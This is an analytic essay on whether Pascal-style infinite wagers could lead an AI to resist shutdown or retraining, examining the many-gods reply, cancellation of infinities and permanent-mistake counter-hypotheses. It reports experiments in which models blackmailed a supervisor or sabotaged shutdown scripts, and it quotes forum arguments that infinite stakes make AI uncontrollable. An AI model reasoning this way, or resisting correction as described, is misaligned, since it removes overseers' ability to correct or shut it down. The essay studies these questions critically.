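# Infinite wagers for AI resisting correction: the many-gods reply and leftover asymmetries

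## The infinite wager against accepting correction

An infinite wager is an argument that any positive chance of an infinite gain outweighs all finite considerations. The most famous is Pascal's Wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument for believing in God. In the AI version, an AI that chooses by expected value notices a tiny chance that stopping its human overseers from shutting it down or retraining it would lead to something infinitely good. That chance outweighs any finite reason to accept correction, so the AI resists. The usual answer is the many-gods reply from the debate over Pascal, which holds that some other god might punish the belief that Pascal's God rewards. Similarly, perhaps resisting the overseers also has a tiny chance of an infinite loss, and the two chances offset each other. Philosophers have written a great deal about Pascal and a fair amount about AIs that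 resist shutdown, but very little about the two together, so anyone assessing the AI version has to adapt most of the reasoning from the older debate.

Correction means human overseers shutting down, retraining or otherwise changing an AI. Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction and not work against it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, quotes a fuller definition from Nate Soares and colleagues (2015), in which a corrigible system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. An AI can defer, by accepting correction, or resist, by acting to prevent it. Real systems have options in between, such as complying while objecting,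 but these two acts are enough to state the wager.

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The expected utility of an act is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson give the example of a coin bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. For someone with a credence of 0.5 in each outcome, taking the bet has an expected utility of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5. Refusing has an expected utility of 0, so someone who maximizes expected utility takes the bet.

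### Pascal's argument in its standard form

Pascal left the argument in unfinished notes, and the modern version is a reconstruction. Hájek and Jackson give it three premises, as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager*:

1. The possible outcomes have the values in the table below, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite numbers.
2. Rationality requires a positive credence that God exists.
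3. Rationality requires maximizing expected utility.

| | God exists (credence p) | God does not exist (credence 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

Adding any ordinary number to ∞ gives ∞, and so does multiplying ∞ by any positive number. Wagering for God therefore has an expected utility of (p × ∞) + (1 − p) × f₁ = ∞, while wagering against has p × f₂ + (1 − p) × f₃, which is finite. On this argument, a rational person wagers for God whatever the size of p, as long as it is positive. Pascal first treated the matter as a coin toss, then saw that he didn't need even odds. He wrote that so long as the chances of losing are finite in number, "there is no time to hesitate, you must give all".

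Every premise has critics. The one about credence matters most for an AI, because 0 × ∞ counts as 0, so a credence of exactly 0 would stop the argument. Hájek and Jackson discuss a principle called regularity, on which a reasonable person gives credence 0 only to impossibilities, and they note that philosophers disagree about it. An AI that learns from evidence has a practical reason to follow something like regularity. Under Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating credences, a hypothesis that starts at 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence. Designers who want a system that can revise its credences will therefore be reluctant to have it assign 0 to a hypothesis.

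### The same table for an AI

Hájek and Jackson don't apply the table to correction, but it can be extended to that case. Let H be the hypothesis that resisting correction would bring some infinite good and that deferring would lose it. The AI has credence p in H, and every other entry in the table is finite.

| | H is true (credence p) | H is false (credence 1 − p) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
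| Resist | ∞ | r | ∞ |
| Defer | d₁ | d₂ | finite |

A finite version shows how p loses its importance. The numbers are purely an illustration. Suppose deferring is worth 100 whether or not H is true, resisting is worth −1,000,000 if H is false, and resisting is worth some large finite amount G if H is true. Resisting has the higher expected utility when

p × G − (1 − p) × 1,000,000 > 100,

which works out to p > 1,000,100 / (G + 1,000,000). If G is a billion, the AI needs a credence in H of about 1 in 1,000 before resisting looks better. If G is a trillion, about 1 in a million will do. The threshold keeps falling as G grows, and for any positive p, however small, some G is large enough. With ∞ in place of G, the only credence that fails to clear the threshold is 0.

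Penalties and evidence are the ordinary ways of changing a rational agent's mind, but neither has any effect within this table. If the overseers increase the penalty for resistance from −1,000,000 to −1,000,000,000,000, the top row stays at ∞. If they show the AI excellent evidence against H, p gets smaller but remains positive, so the top row is still ∞.

Denying that infinite value makes sense doesn't fully solve the problem either. Hájek and Jackson observe that Pascal was addressing a finite number of people, so one of them has the smallest positive credence in God, and a large enough finite reward would move even that person. A large enough finite reward would likewise move any particular AI with a given p.

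The most questionable entry is d₁, the value of deferring when H is true. It has to be finite, so deferring must leave no chance of the infinite good. Antony Duff and Alan Hájek raised a similar objection to Pascal. If you toss a coin and wager for God only on heads, you have half a chance of an infinite expectation. Half of ∞ is ∞, so the coin toss is as good as wagering outright. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's extreme case, even ignoring the question and going for a hamburger has infinite expectation, since you might still end up wagering for God one day.

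Suppose an AI has a one-in-a-million credence that, if it defers, its overseers will later restore it or a successor will reach the same infinite good. Its expected utility from deferring is then also infinite. Deferring and resisting tie, so maximizing expected utility no longer favours resisting.

In defense of Pascal, George Schlesinger proposed that when expected utilities are infinite, the agent should choose the act most likely to bring about the infinite outcome. This is a sensible way to break the tie, since most people would rather have a 0.9 chance of heaven than a 0.1 chance. But under this rule, the wager supports resisting correction only if the AI believes that resisting makes the infinite good more likely than deferring does, rather than merely possible.

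### Where an infinite stake could come from

The most concrete candidate comes from physics. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, describes Dyson's Wager, in which a donor has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. One would spend it on bednets and is certain to prevent one death from malaria. The other does speculative research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future of the universe. If the universe has the right structure, positronium computers might run blissful human minds forever. The donation has a tiny probability, which Wilkinson lets be as low as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, of making this research succeed and bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. On a theory that ranks outcomes by adding up the value of all lives without limit, the research still has the higher expected value.

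The idea behind the case comes from the physicist Freeman Dyson, who argued in 1979 that a finite supply of energy could support endless computation if the computation hibernated from time to time and the universe had a particular structure. Wilkinson grants that our universe probably doesn't have that structure, and cites Anders Sandberg's argument that neither Dyson's scheme nor a rival one by Frank Tipler is likely to work. The wager requires only that success be possible, even if it is unlikely.

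Wilkinson's donor is a human choosing between charities. The wager about correction replaces the donor with an AI whose value system counts blissful lives without limit and whose overseers decide to retrain it. Wilkinson stipulates that the research succeeds "with (and only with)" the donation, and the AI would have to believe something similar about itself. But positronium computing is a project for the distant future. After a shutdown this week, humans, the corrected system or some later system would still have an enormous stretch of time in which they could take it up, and even a century's delay would leave an endless future just as long. The AI therefore needs a reason to think that correction would permanently prevent the infinite good, or at least make it less likely, and that its own unsupervised efforts are more likely to succeed than everyone else's.

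Moral theories can bring in infinities without any exotic physics. Hájek and Jackson cite work by Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele on duty-based theories that give the violation of a duty infinite negative utility, and Anthony Kenny's view that a worldwide nuclear war would have infinite negative utility. An AI would need only a small credence in such a theory, not full acceptance. The infinite entry in the table is now a −∞ in the bottom row, because deferring would lead the retrained system to do the forbidden thing, or leave nobody to prevent the war, and resisting would avoid that. Here too, the link to correction is the doubtful part. It's hard to name a seriously proposed duty that requires a machine to escape retraining, and a duty not to deceive would often forbid the means of escape.

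Designers could also deliberately build an infinite weight into a system. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) recommends doing this in favor of deferring. In its scheme, an instruction to shut down has strict priority over the task, as though obeying it were worth infinitely more, so no amount of success at the task could justify evading it.

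The infinite payoff could also come from a religious hypothesis, as it does in Pascal's wager. Pascal's reward goes to those who wager for God, which has no obvious connection with shutdown. To justify resisting correction, an AI would need a more specific hypothesis, such as a god who rewards machines for staying in operation or a saving faith that retraining would erase. Such hypotheses are very easy to invent, which is a large part of the problem with them.

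Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the shutdown problem for more than a decade, think there is a general reason to expect that correction would forfeit whatever an AI values most. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a forum post that reproduces their argument, uses the example of an AI that wants to fill the world with as many titanium cubes as possible. Cubes are more likely to be made if there are agents that want them, and the AI is one of those agents. If its developers retrain it to want something else, the world will contain fewer cubes, so retraining is a loss by the AI's current values. If the AI values endless blissful lives instead of cubes, the loss is infinite.

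Thorstad thinks arguments of this kind need more premises than their proponents supply. An AI may have several goals, possibly including respect for human preferences, and showing that staying in operation helps with one goal doesn't show that it helps with the set as a whole. This is a fair objection to the ordinary argument, but it is weaker against the infinite wager, because a single goal with infinite weight would outweigh all the others combined. Proponents of the wager would still have to show that the AI has such a goal and that correction would set it back.

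### Who has argued this way

Explicit versions of the argument are hard to find, and the clearest are forum posts. The bluntest is *AGI is uncontrollable, alignment is impossible*, which a user called Donatas posted on LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and AI, apparently in 2023. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI with human-level ability across most tasks.) Donatas starts from the principle that if an outcome with infinite utility is on offer, however improbable, the actions leading to it must dominate an agent's behaviour. Donatas then takes Gödel's incompleteness theorem and Fitch's paradox of knowability (a proof that if every truth can be known, somebody already knows each one) to suggest that some truths may be unknowable. So nobody can rule out that an outcome with infinite utility exists, and the probability that one exists is above zero. Donatas concludes that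 any agent that discovers this becomes uncontrollable.

Most of the replies were critical. One commenter objected that nobody had defined "outcome with infinite utility", so the phrase might be nonsense and have no probability. Another said that assigning it a probability was like assigning one to the idea that dividing by zero gives a result. A third thought a program could quite feasibly be extremely capable and not care about infinite outcomes.

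The complaint about definitions is probably too quick, since Dyson's Wager gives the phrase a clear enough meaning for anyone who adds up the value of lives. The bigger problem is that even if Donatas is right that no one can rule out an infinitely good outcome, it doesn't follow that resisting correction leads to it and deferring doesn't.

Donatas tries to close the gap in a companion post, *god vs ai scientifically*. There the AI suspects that there may be a fundamental goal it ought to prefer to the one its developers gave it. It doesn't know what that goal is, so it has to search, and searching takes power. The discussion in the comments turned to an "anti-Pascal's Wager", an opposite wager that refutes the original. Donatas accepted the refutation but held that after evaluating all the wagers and anti-wagers "you are left with power seeking", because it is always better to have more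 power. The commenter replied that an agent who has dismissed the wager has the same goals and options as before, and that gaining power takes effort and resources the agent could use for those goals. The commenter has the better argument if the opposing wagers cancel completely, but neither of them asked whether they do.

Jake, a philosophy student at UC Berkeley, made a more careful case in a research project called "Fanaticism in AI" and posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Fanaticism is the view that any sure finite good is worse than a tiny chance of some sufficiently large good. Jake builds on Wilkinson's paper, which defends this view. Jake argues that superintelligences will be fanatical because they will follow instrumental rationality, and any agent that does so will be fanatical. To support the claim that superintelligences will follow instrumental rationality, Jake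 points to the work of Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell and to the role of means-ends reasoning in machine learning.

A commenter questioned the step from rationality to fanaticism because a superintelligence might have a bounded utility function, one with a ceiling on how good any outcome can be. Jake agreed that this could happen but leaned towards expecting fanatical systems more often, while admitting there was little basis for this. Jake's conclusion also doesn't show that a fanatical AI would resist correction. Such an AI takes long shots when the prize is big enough, and Jake thinks the results could be good or bad depending on the situation. Whether the best long shot involves resisting or deferring depends on what the AI believes about each.

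Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) raised a similar worry earlier. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to kill a number of people too large to write out in ordinary notation. Yudkowsky feared that if an AI multiplied probabilities by stakes, the slightest imbalance between such far-fetched scenarios would determine everything it did. He kept the stakes finite because he thought it easy enough to argue that infinite ones cancel. Derek Leben, whom Hájek and Jackson also cite, applies Pascal's wager to the human decision about whether to pursue AI, arguing that people shouldn't because it might bring an infinite loss.

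### Whether trained systems reason this way

All of the arguments for a wagering AI assume that it maximizes expected utility. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes this as the standard assumption about instrumental rationality in machine learning and AI safety. The assumption makes proofs easier, but it may not fit the systems that companies actually train. Developers adjust a language model's parameters until it predicts text well, then adjust them further so that its answers earn high scores. Nobody has to specify a utility function for the finished system to maximize, and no round of training ever gives an infinite reward. The resulting system could be very capable and still give no special weight to a 1-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of endless bliss, just as many people understand Pascal's argument and don't change how they live.

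Some direct evidence comes from the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if heads comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The chance of stopping at toss n is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is 2ⁿ dollars, so each possible length adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. A strict maximizer of expected dollars would pay any price to play. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 language models, the newest from April 2026, for the most they would pay. Finite bids came from 25 or 26 of the models, depending on how much randomness the sampling allowed, with medians of $20 and $10.

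When the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, which lowers its expected value to $21, most of the models (25 or 26 of the 28) did track the expected value. So most of them can calculate it and will act on it when it is modest, but not when it is infinite. This is only mildly reassuring, because an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent with real options would act. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiments don't identify what inside the models produces the pattern.

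Other results are mixed. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory, a leading psychological account of how people choose between gambles, captures the risk preferences of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small Google model. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models more often choose what they rate highest. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models picked their top-rated option more than 60% of the time. This is far from showing that a model would multiply a tiny probability by an infinite payoff. Still, the trend is towards the kind of choice the wager requires, so the reply from training is much safer as a claim about present systems than about future ones.

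AI systems have resisted shutdown in experiments, and Thorstad reviews the main cases. In one, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor called off the shutdown. In another, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the script between 88% and 95% of the time. Benavoli and colleagues describe the motive as finishing the task.

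Neither they nor Thorstad report any system, deployed or experimental, that resisted correction because of an infinite stake. Schlatter's experiment also provides evidence against that explanation. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, though only to 72% in Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. An AI that resisted because of an infinite stake would have no reason to comply with a clearer prompt, since an instruction carries only finite weight.

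## Counter-hypotheses on which resisting brings infinite loss

An AI that did reason from infinite stakes would still have to decide which hypotheses to include in its decision table. The wager as stated has two columns, one where resisting correction brings an infinite good and one where nothing infinite happens. Pascal's table has the same structure, and critics have attacked it for this since the eighteenth century.

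### From Diderot's imam to the perverse master

Denis Diderot dismissed Pascal's argument by remarking that an imam could reason just as well this way. *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (Pasternack, 2012) notes that Voltaire had a similar worry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* turns Diderot's remark into a table with two gods. If Yahweh exists, worshippers of Yahweh get an infinite reward and worshippers of Allah an infinite punishment. If Allah exists, the payoffs are reversed, so the table favours neither religion.

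This helps the atheist less than it seems to. Craig Duncan, in a chapter also called *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, considers a table with a god who saves only Christians, a god who saves only Muslims, and no god. Both religions have infinite expected utility and unbelief has only finite expected utility, so the wager gives no reason to prefer either religion but still counts against atheism. Adding a god who saves everyone helps only a little, because the atheist then wins in one column while each believer wins in two. The atheist needs a god who saves skeptics and annihilates believers. Duncan reports that Leslie Stephen seems to have been the first to use such a god against Pascal, in 1898, though David Hume had already suggested that a god who took offence at human folly would spare only the philosophical skeptics.

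In the 1960s Antony Flew argued that there are infinitely many possibilities, and James Cargile showed how easily one can multiply them by imagining, for each real number, a god who prefers contemplating that number to doing anything else. Martin (1983) developed the objection in detail in *Pascal's Wager as an Argument for Not Believing in God*. Martin's "Perverse Master" inflicts infinite torment on anyone who believes in any supernatural being, including the Perverse Master, and gives infinite bliss to anyone who believes in none. Martin adds an Anti-Perverse Master, who rewards belief in either of these two masters and nothing else. Martin thinks that for every such being we can conceive of another whose rewards and punishments offset the first one's.

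Martin concludes that the infinities cancel. Cancellation is the claim that opposed infinite stakes offset each other, leaving finite reasons to decide, and Martin thinks the finite reasons favour unbelief, partly because people who expect no divine help have to deal with their own problems. (Martin treats the opposed infinities as adding up to zero, although ∞ − ∞ has no value in the usual arithmetic.)

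The believer could add another god to make the wager favor belief again. Martin replies that the unbeliever can then add another, and so on forever. If the exchange stops, the loser is whoever failed to persuade the other side that the latest god is possible. That may be fine for a debate between two people, but an AI reasoning alone plays both sides, and its decision about shutdown shouldn't depend on whether it stopped after an odd or an even number of gods. It needs to know how much credence the hypotheses on each side deserve in total, and Martin's procedure doesn't provide that.

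In 1994, Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober gave a version of the objection that doesn't require a god. *Pascal's wager revisited* (Jordan, 1998) describes their "deviant theology", in which atheists enjoy an infinitely good existence after death and theists suffer. This could simply be how nature works, even if no god exists. Because nobody has to hand out the infinite payoff, the objection is much easier to carry over to AI.

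### Four kinds of rival hypothesis

These rivals change the table in different ways. In *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, Oppy distinguishes six sorts of god, including Jealous Gods, who reward all and only those who wager for them, and Very Nice Gods, who reward everyone. For an AI choosing between resisting and deferring, four kinds of hypothesis are enough. The table below adapts the religious cases to AI, which none of these philosophers discuss. It splits resisting in two because an AI that escapes correction still has to decide what to do next.

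| | The wager's own hypothesis | Rival source | Reversed reward | Reward for the opposite act | Reward either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resist, then pursue project A | ∞ | finite | −∞ | finite | ∞ |
| Resist, then pursue project B | finite | ∞ | −∞ | finite | ∞ |
| Defer | finite | finite | finite | ∞ | ∞ |

A rival source of infinite value is the AI counterpart of Diderot's imam. Suppose an AI could run blissful minds on positronium computers or create new universes in a laboratory, but not both. It no longer knows which project to pursue, but both require it to escape, so it has no new reason to defer. Some of Pascal's defenders say that even if the wager can't choose a religion, it "at least gets us to theism". In the same way, an AI with several incompatible schemes for endless bliss would still conclude that it should resist.

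Rewards that come either way are harmless for a different reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* imagines "supreme pleasure machines" that give infinite utility whatever anyone believes. For an AI, the hypothesis might be that the universe is infinitely large and already contains infinitely many blissful lives. Resisting and deferring then tie at ∞, but Schlesinger's tie-breaking rule restores the wager's advantage. If, for example, the AI has a credence of 0.1 in the reward that comes either way and one in a million in the wager's own hypothesis, the chance of an infinite good is 0.100001 if it resists and 0.1 if it defers. The difference is still one in a million, as it was before. Pasternack similarly argues that a bet on universal salvation is wasted, because you are saved regardless.

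The remaining hypotheses are those on which the payoff depends on whether the AI resists or defers, and which favor deferring. These are the counter-hypotheses proper, on which the act the wager recommends brings an infinite loss or the opposite act brings an infinite gain. On Martin's Perverse Master hypothesis, both are true.

An infinite gain from deferring is fairly easy to imagine. Perhaps endless bliss will take a very long joint effort by humans and AIs, and humans will keep building AIs only as long as AIs accept correction. One escape would lead to a permanent ban and end the effort. This hypothesis has no negative infinity, so both acts have an expected utility of ∞ and the arithmetic stays well defined. Under Schlesinger's rule, the AI should defer if it finds this hypothesis more likely than the wager's.

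Anyone can invent a punisher who would impose an infinite loss for resisting, such as a god who torments disobedient machines or someone who runs our world as a simulation and punishes programs that escape. Resisting could also bring an infinite loss without any punishment.

### A mistake that becomes permanent

In a version of Dyson's Wager with an AI in the donor's place, the AI gives a tiny credence to the hypothesis that if it avoids retraining, its positronium computers will run blissful minds forever. That hypothesis assumes that the AI can tell which minds are blissful. But if its training rewarded it for building minds that report being happy, the minds it goes on to build might report happiness while they suffer. Its overseers might have caught the error and retrained it, but once it has escaped them, the computers keep running and the suffering never ends. On the theory of value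 behind Dyson's Wager, this outcome is worth −∞.

The permanent-mistake hypothesis is much less contrived than a punishing god because it shares nearly all its premises with the wager. Both require a universe that permits endless computation, an AI powerful enough to shape what happens there, and effects that nobody later undoes. Someone who rejects the physics, or thinks no AI could have that much lasting influence, has to give up this version of the wager along with the counter-hypothesis. The permanent-mistake hypothesis adds only that the AI is wrong about something important, whereas the punishing-god hypothesis needs a separate account of where the god came from and why it hates disobedient machines.

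The closest religious parallel is an argument in *Reversing Pascal*. If there is a God who cares deeply about how individuals behave, this God would arguably punish religious wrongdoers more severely than secular ones, so becoming religious adds risk. This argument also doesn't need a second, perverse god, because the risk comes from the God that Pascal's reader was already considering.

Not every mistake would lead to endless suffering, and perhaps most would lead to something worthless, such as a galaxy full of computers with no conscious minds in them. Resisting then has only finite value, while deferring has infinite value because the corrected system would have built minds that really were blissful. This still counts against resisting, since the AI would forgo an infinite gain. When the infinite stake comes from an absolute duty, the matching mistake is to misunderstand the duty, and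 a single deception during the escape could turn out to be the forbidden act.

The permanent-mistake hypothesis has a serious limitation, which is that the mistake must count as one by the AI's own values. The AI in MIRI's example wants titanium cubes. Humans would consider an eternity of cubes a catastrophe, but the AI would consider it a success, and learning that its developers had meant it to want something else wouldn't change its expected utilities. The hypothesis can influence an AI only if the AI could be wrong about whether it is getting what it values, or if it values something it may have misunderstood, such as what is really good or what its developers intended. The overseers must also be more likely than the AI to notice the mistake. They wouldn't help the cube-making AI get what it values, because they would correct it away from making cubes. The hypothesis therefore offers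 the least protection against AIs whose values are furthest from ours.

A second objection is that the AI could fix its own mistakes after escaping. If it did, the harm would be finite, even if the error lasted a thousand years. So the hypothesis has to be that the AI never finds the error, or finds it and can't undo it. This is plausible, because an AI that checks its minds for bliss using the same faulty idea of bliss will keep concluding that they are blissful. It may seem likely that a very capable AI with endless time would find the error eventually, but the wager needed only a tiny positive credence, and its defenders can't demand more for the counter-hypothesis.

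The overseers can make permanent mistakes too. They might retrain an AI with good values into one with terrible values, which nobody ever changes again. In that column of the table, deferring has a value of −∞. Anyone who allows for a permanent mistake by the AI must also allow for one by the humans, so the same premises about lasting influence yield hypotheses on both sides. However, accepting a correction today usually leaves room for another tomorrow, while successful resistance is supposed to end corrections. How much this difference matters depends on evidence about AIs and their overseers, which the table doesn't contain.

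### Which hypotheses an AI may ignore

Pascal's defenders have mostly answered the many-gods objection by excluding most of those gods from the decision table. Some count only "genuine options", a phrase from William James, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that nobody has clearly defined it. Jeff Jordan's best-known test is tradition. Generations of inquirers have examined the major religions, but not the gods that philosophers invent for an argument. Jordan considers such "cooked-up" gods so implausible that we may ignore them, as we ignore the chance that a tossed coin will land on its edge. William Lycan and George Schlesinger appeal to simplicity instead.

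In the 1998 article Jordan goes further and allows a credence of exactly 0 for a theology with nothing in its favour beyond logical possibility. Jordan admits that a clever enough bookmaker could then offer a series of bets that each look fair to you but together guarantee a loss. He accepts this risk because the bookmaker would have to be nearly omniscient. He also restricts the wager to "live" hypotheses, meaning those you could adopt without rebuilding most of your other beliefs. For most people, these include theism but not Druidism.

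Saka (2001), in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*, rejects both tradition and simplicity as filters, since an invented hypothesis might still be true for all we know. In the Internet Encyclopedia article, Saka also argues that it seems irrational to drop an option you admit is possible when the stakes are high enough. This is hard for a Pascalian to answer, because the wager depends on taking small probabilities seriously. Saka adds that real religions also pose a problem for the wager. In one form of atheistic Buddhism, you reach nirvana only by clearing your mind, which belief in God would prevent.

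Pasternack wants to defend the wager but finds the appeal to tradition weak. Thomas Aquinas may have been as intelligent as Isaac Newton, but Newton knew about Copernicus and Galileo, so a view that satisfied Aquinas hasn't necessarily passed the tests Newton could have set. The belief that demons spread disease was also traditional for centuries. And under Jordan's test, the first Christians and the first Muslims should have ignored their own religions, which had no tradition yet.

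Tradition is almost useless to an AI deciding about correction. Endless computation is a recent idea, and the explicit case for resisting correction because of infinite stakes is newer still. A strict test of tradition would rule out both the permanent-mistake hypothesis and the wager's own hypothesis, so the AI would have to decide on finite reasons. People who want AIs to defer may like that result, but the test is a bad way to reach it because it would also rule out anything new about advanced AI, however good the evidence. The coin comparison doesn't help the wager either. Coins land on their edges far more often than once in 10¹⁰⁰ tosses, so an AI that ignored that possibility would also have to ignore Dyson's Wager at Wilkinson's odds.

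Jordan's other tests are more useful, and the permanent mistake does well on them. If the AI may give a credence of 0 to hypotheses that have no evidence, it can dismiss the gods who punish machines. The permanent mistake is supported by whatever evidence the wager has for endless computation, and by the fact that training sometimes produces systems that don't do what their developers wanted. It is also live for any AI that takes the wager seriously, since such an AI already believes its influence might last forever and only has to accept that it might be wrong. Simplicity doesn't exclude it either, because the wager's hypothesis assumes that the AI is right about what it values, and being right is no simpler than being wrong.

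Saka's more permissive view admits the permanent mistake as a possibility, along with every other hypothesis. The decision table then includes an endless variety of gods who love escaped machines and gods who hate them, so the AI can't justify deferring merely by pointing to a counter-hypothesis. It has to compare credences. Duncan thinks the religious debate also comes down to comparing credences, and argues that a responsible person shouldn't find the Christian-favouring god any more likely than the skeptic-favouring one.

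The filter that most threatens the permanent mistake is Pasternack's alternative to tradition. Pasternack argues that a wagerer can't sincerely choose a hypothesis that undermines the reasoning behind the choice. Suppose a god sends people to heaven or hell according to whether they wear purple slippers indoors, because slippers really are the most important thing in the world. To accept this, you'd have to accept that your sense of value is hopelessly unreliable, and then you couldn't trust your judgment that heaven is worth wanting. An AI might make the same objection to the permanent mistake, arguing that if its values are wrong, it has no reason to trust a table that it filled in using them.

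To have reason to defer, an AI only has to give some credence to the possibility that its values are wrong. Someone who suspects they've had too much to drink can still work out that they should hand over the car keys, even though the suspicion is partly about their own judgment. The AI's mistake might also be narrow. It could be right that suffering is bad and right about how to add up lives, but wrong about which of its computers are suffering.

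## What happens when infinite gains and losses are added

Suppose an AI gives some credence to an infinite gain from resisting correction and some to an infinite loss. People who say that the two "cancel" could mean any of three things:

- The gain and the loss add up to zero, so finite reasons decide.
- Their sum has no value, so expected utility doesn't rank resisting against deferring.
- Resisting and deferring are both infinitely good, so they tie.

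Martin had in mind a sum of zero. *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* instead uses rival gods to produce ties among many wagers that all have infinite expected utility.

The many-gods reply works only if the infinite gains and losses cancel to zero. If the acts instead tie at infinite value, finite reasons can't decide between them, because each act's total already includes those reasons and ∞ + 100 is no larger than ∞. The AI could adopt a further rule that finite reasons break ties. But Schlesinger's rule, which favours the act most likely to bring about the infinite good, is at least as justified as a tie-breaker, and following it might lead the AI to resist correction.

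### Why the sum has no value

The extended real numbers are the ordinary real numbers plus ∞ and −∞. The wager already relies on their rules, since it treats ∞ times a tiny credence as ∞. Meacham's *Difference Minimizing Theory* lists these rules, which give ∞ − ∞ no value. Suppose it were 0. Then (1 + ∞) − ∞ would be ∞ − ∞ = 0, but 1 + (∞ − ∞) would be 1 + 0 = 1. Any other finite value leads to the same kind of contradiction. A value of ∞ would mean that infinite gains always outweigh infinite losses, and −∞ would mean the reverse.

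Here is the AI's table with a counter-hypothesis added. As before, the letters r and d stand for finite numbers.

| | Resisting brings infinite gain (credence p) | Resisting brings infinite loss (credence q) | Neither (credence 1 − p − q) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | ∞ | −∞ | r | undefined |
| Defer | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ | finite |

The expected utility of resisting is (p × ∞) + (q × −∞) + (1 − p − q) × r. The first product is ∞ and the second is −∞, so the sum is undefined for any positive credences p and q, even if p is 0.5 and q is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

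So even a minute credence in an infinite loss stops the wager, even if the credence in an infinite gain is much larger. But this doesn't restore the finite case for deferring, even when the two credences are exactly equal, because the top row is then undefined rather than r, and no finite number is higher or lower than an undefined value.

The extended real numbers don't allow us to subtract the credences first and write the infinite part as (p − q) × ∞. For example, (2 − 1) × ∞ is ∞, but (2 × ∞) − (1 × ∞) is undefined. Some richer number systems do allow this step, which would give 0 when the credences are equal and an infinite value when they aren't, as most people expect.

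When the expected utility is undefined, the standard theory permits the AI either to resist or to defer. In Meacham's statement of that theory, an act is permissible as long as no available act has a higher expected utility, and neither act here has a higher expected utility than the other. Real software might settle the choice by accident. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, subtracting infinity from infinity gives "not a number", and any test of whether that result is greater or less than another value returns false. A simple program that keeps the first act on its list unless a later one scores higher would therefore choose whichever act its programmer listed first.

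### Deferring is also a gamble

The table assumes that deferring has a finite expected utility. Duff and Hájek's coin-toss objection to Pascal casts doubt on this. Philosophers call it the mixed-strategies objection because letting a coin decide whether to wager mixes the two acts.

In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) extends the objection to everything a person does, even devil worship, so that every act has infinite expected utility. Pascal's conclusion therefore doesn't follow from his premises. Hájek also thinks that practical reasoning is useless if all acts are equally good, and he takes this as a reason not to use such infinities in decision theory at all.

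The objection applies naturally to correction, although Hájek doesn't discuss it. An AI that defers might later be restored or have a successor, but its overseers might also review it and leave it unchanged. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1% chance that they leave it unchanged, and a one-in-a-million chance that it would then produce endless bliss. Deferring then has a 1-in-100-million chance of the infinite good, and so an infinite expected utility. Resisting is also a gamble, since the attempt might fail and leave the overseers in charge.

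The infinite loss is also possible whether the AI resists or defers. If the AI has a flaw that would lead to endless suffering, the overseers might miss it and approve the system. Deferring then has some chance of ∞ and some chance of −∞, so its expected utility is undefined, like that of resisting.

Probably the best ordinary reason for an AI to defer is that overseers who inspect a system are more likely to keep a good one than a flawed one, so inspection should make the infinite loss less likely. This reason fails in the extended real numbers, because reducing the chance of infinite loss has no effect on the expected value unless it falls to 0. Even a reduction from one in a thousand to one in a trillion changes nothing.

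An option with no chance of either infinity would avoid the problem. Hájek and Jackson note that wagering against God with no chance of changing course has a finite expected utility in Pascal's table. The equivalent for an AI would be a correction that was certain to be final. But even an AI that deleted itself should allow for someone restoring a backup, and any positive probability of that brings the problem back.

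An AI that literally calculated this way would therefore have no reason to resist correction or to do anything else, so it would not be the determined resister that the wager describes.

### Comparing the acts state by state

Mark Colyvan proposed a repair in 2008. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains it with the Petrograd game, which always pays $1 more than the St. Petersburg game. The Petrograd game is obviously better, but both have infinite expected value, so the standard theory ranks them equal. Colyvan's relative expectation theory doesn't total each game separately. It takes the difference between the two payoffs in each possible state of the world, multiplies it by the probability of that state, and adds up the results:

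relative expectation of A over B = Σ (probability of state) × (value of A − value of B).

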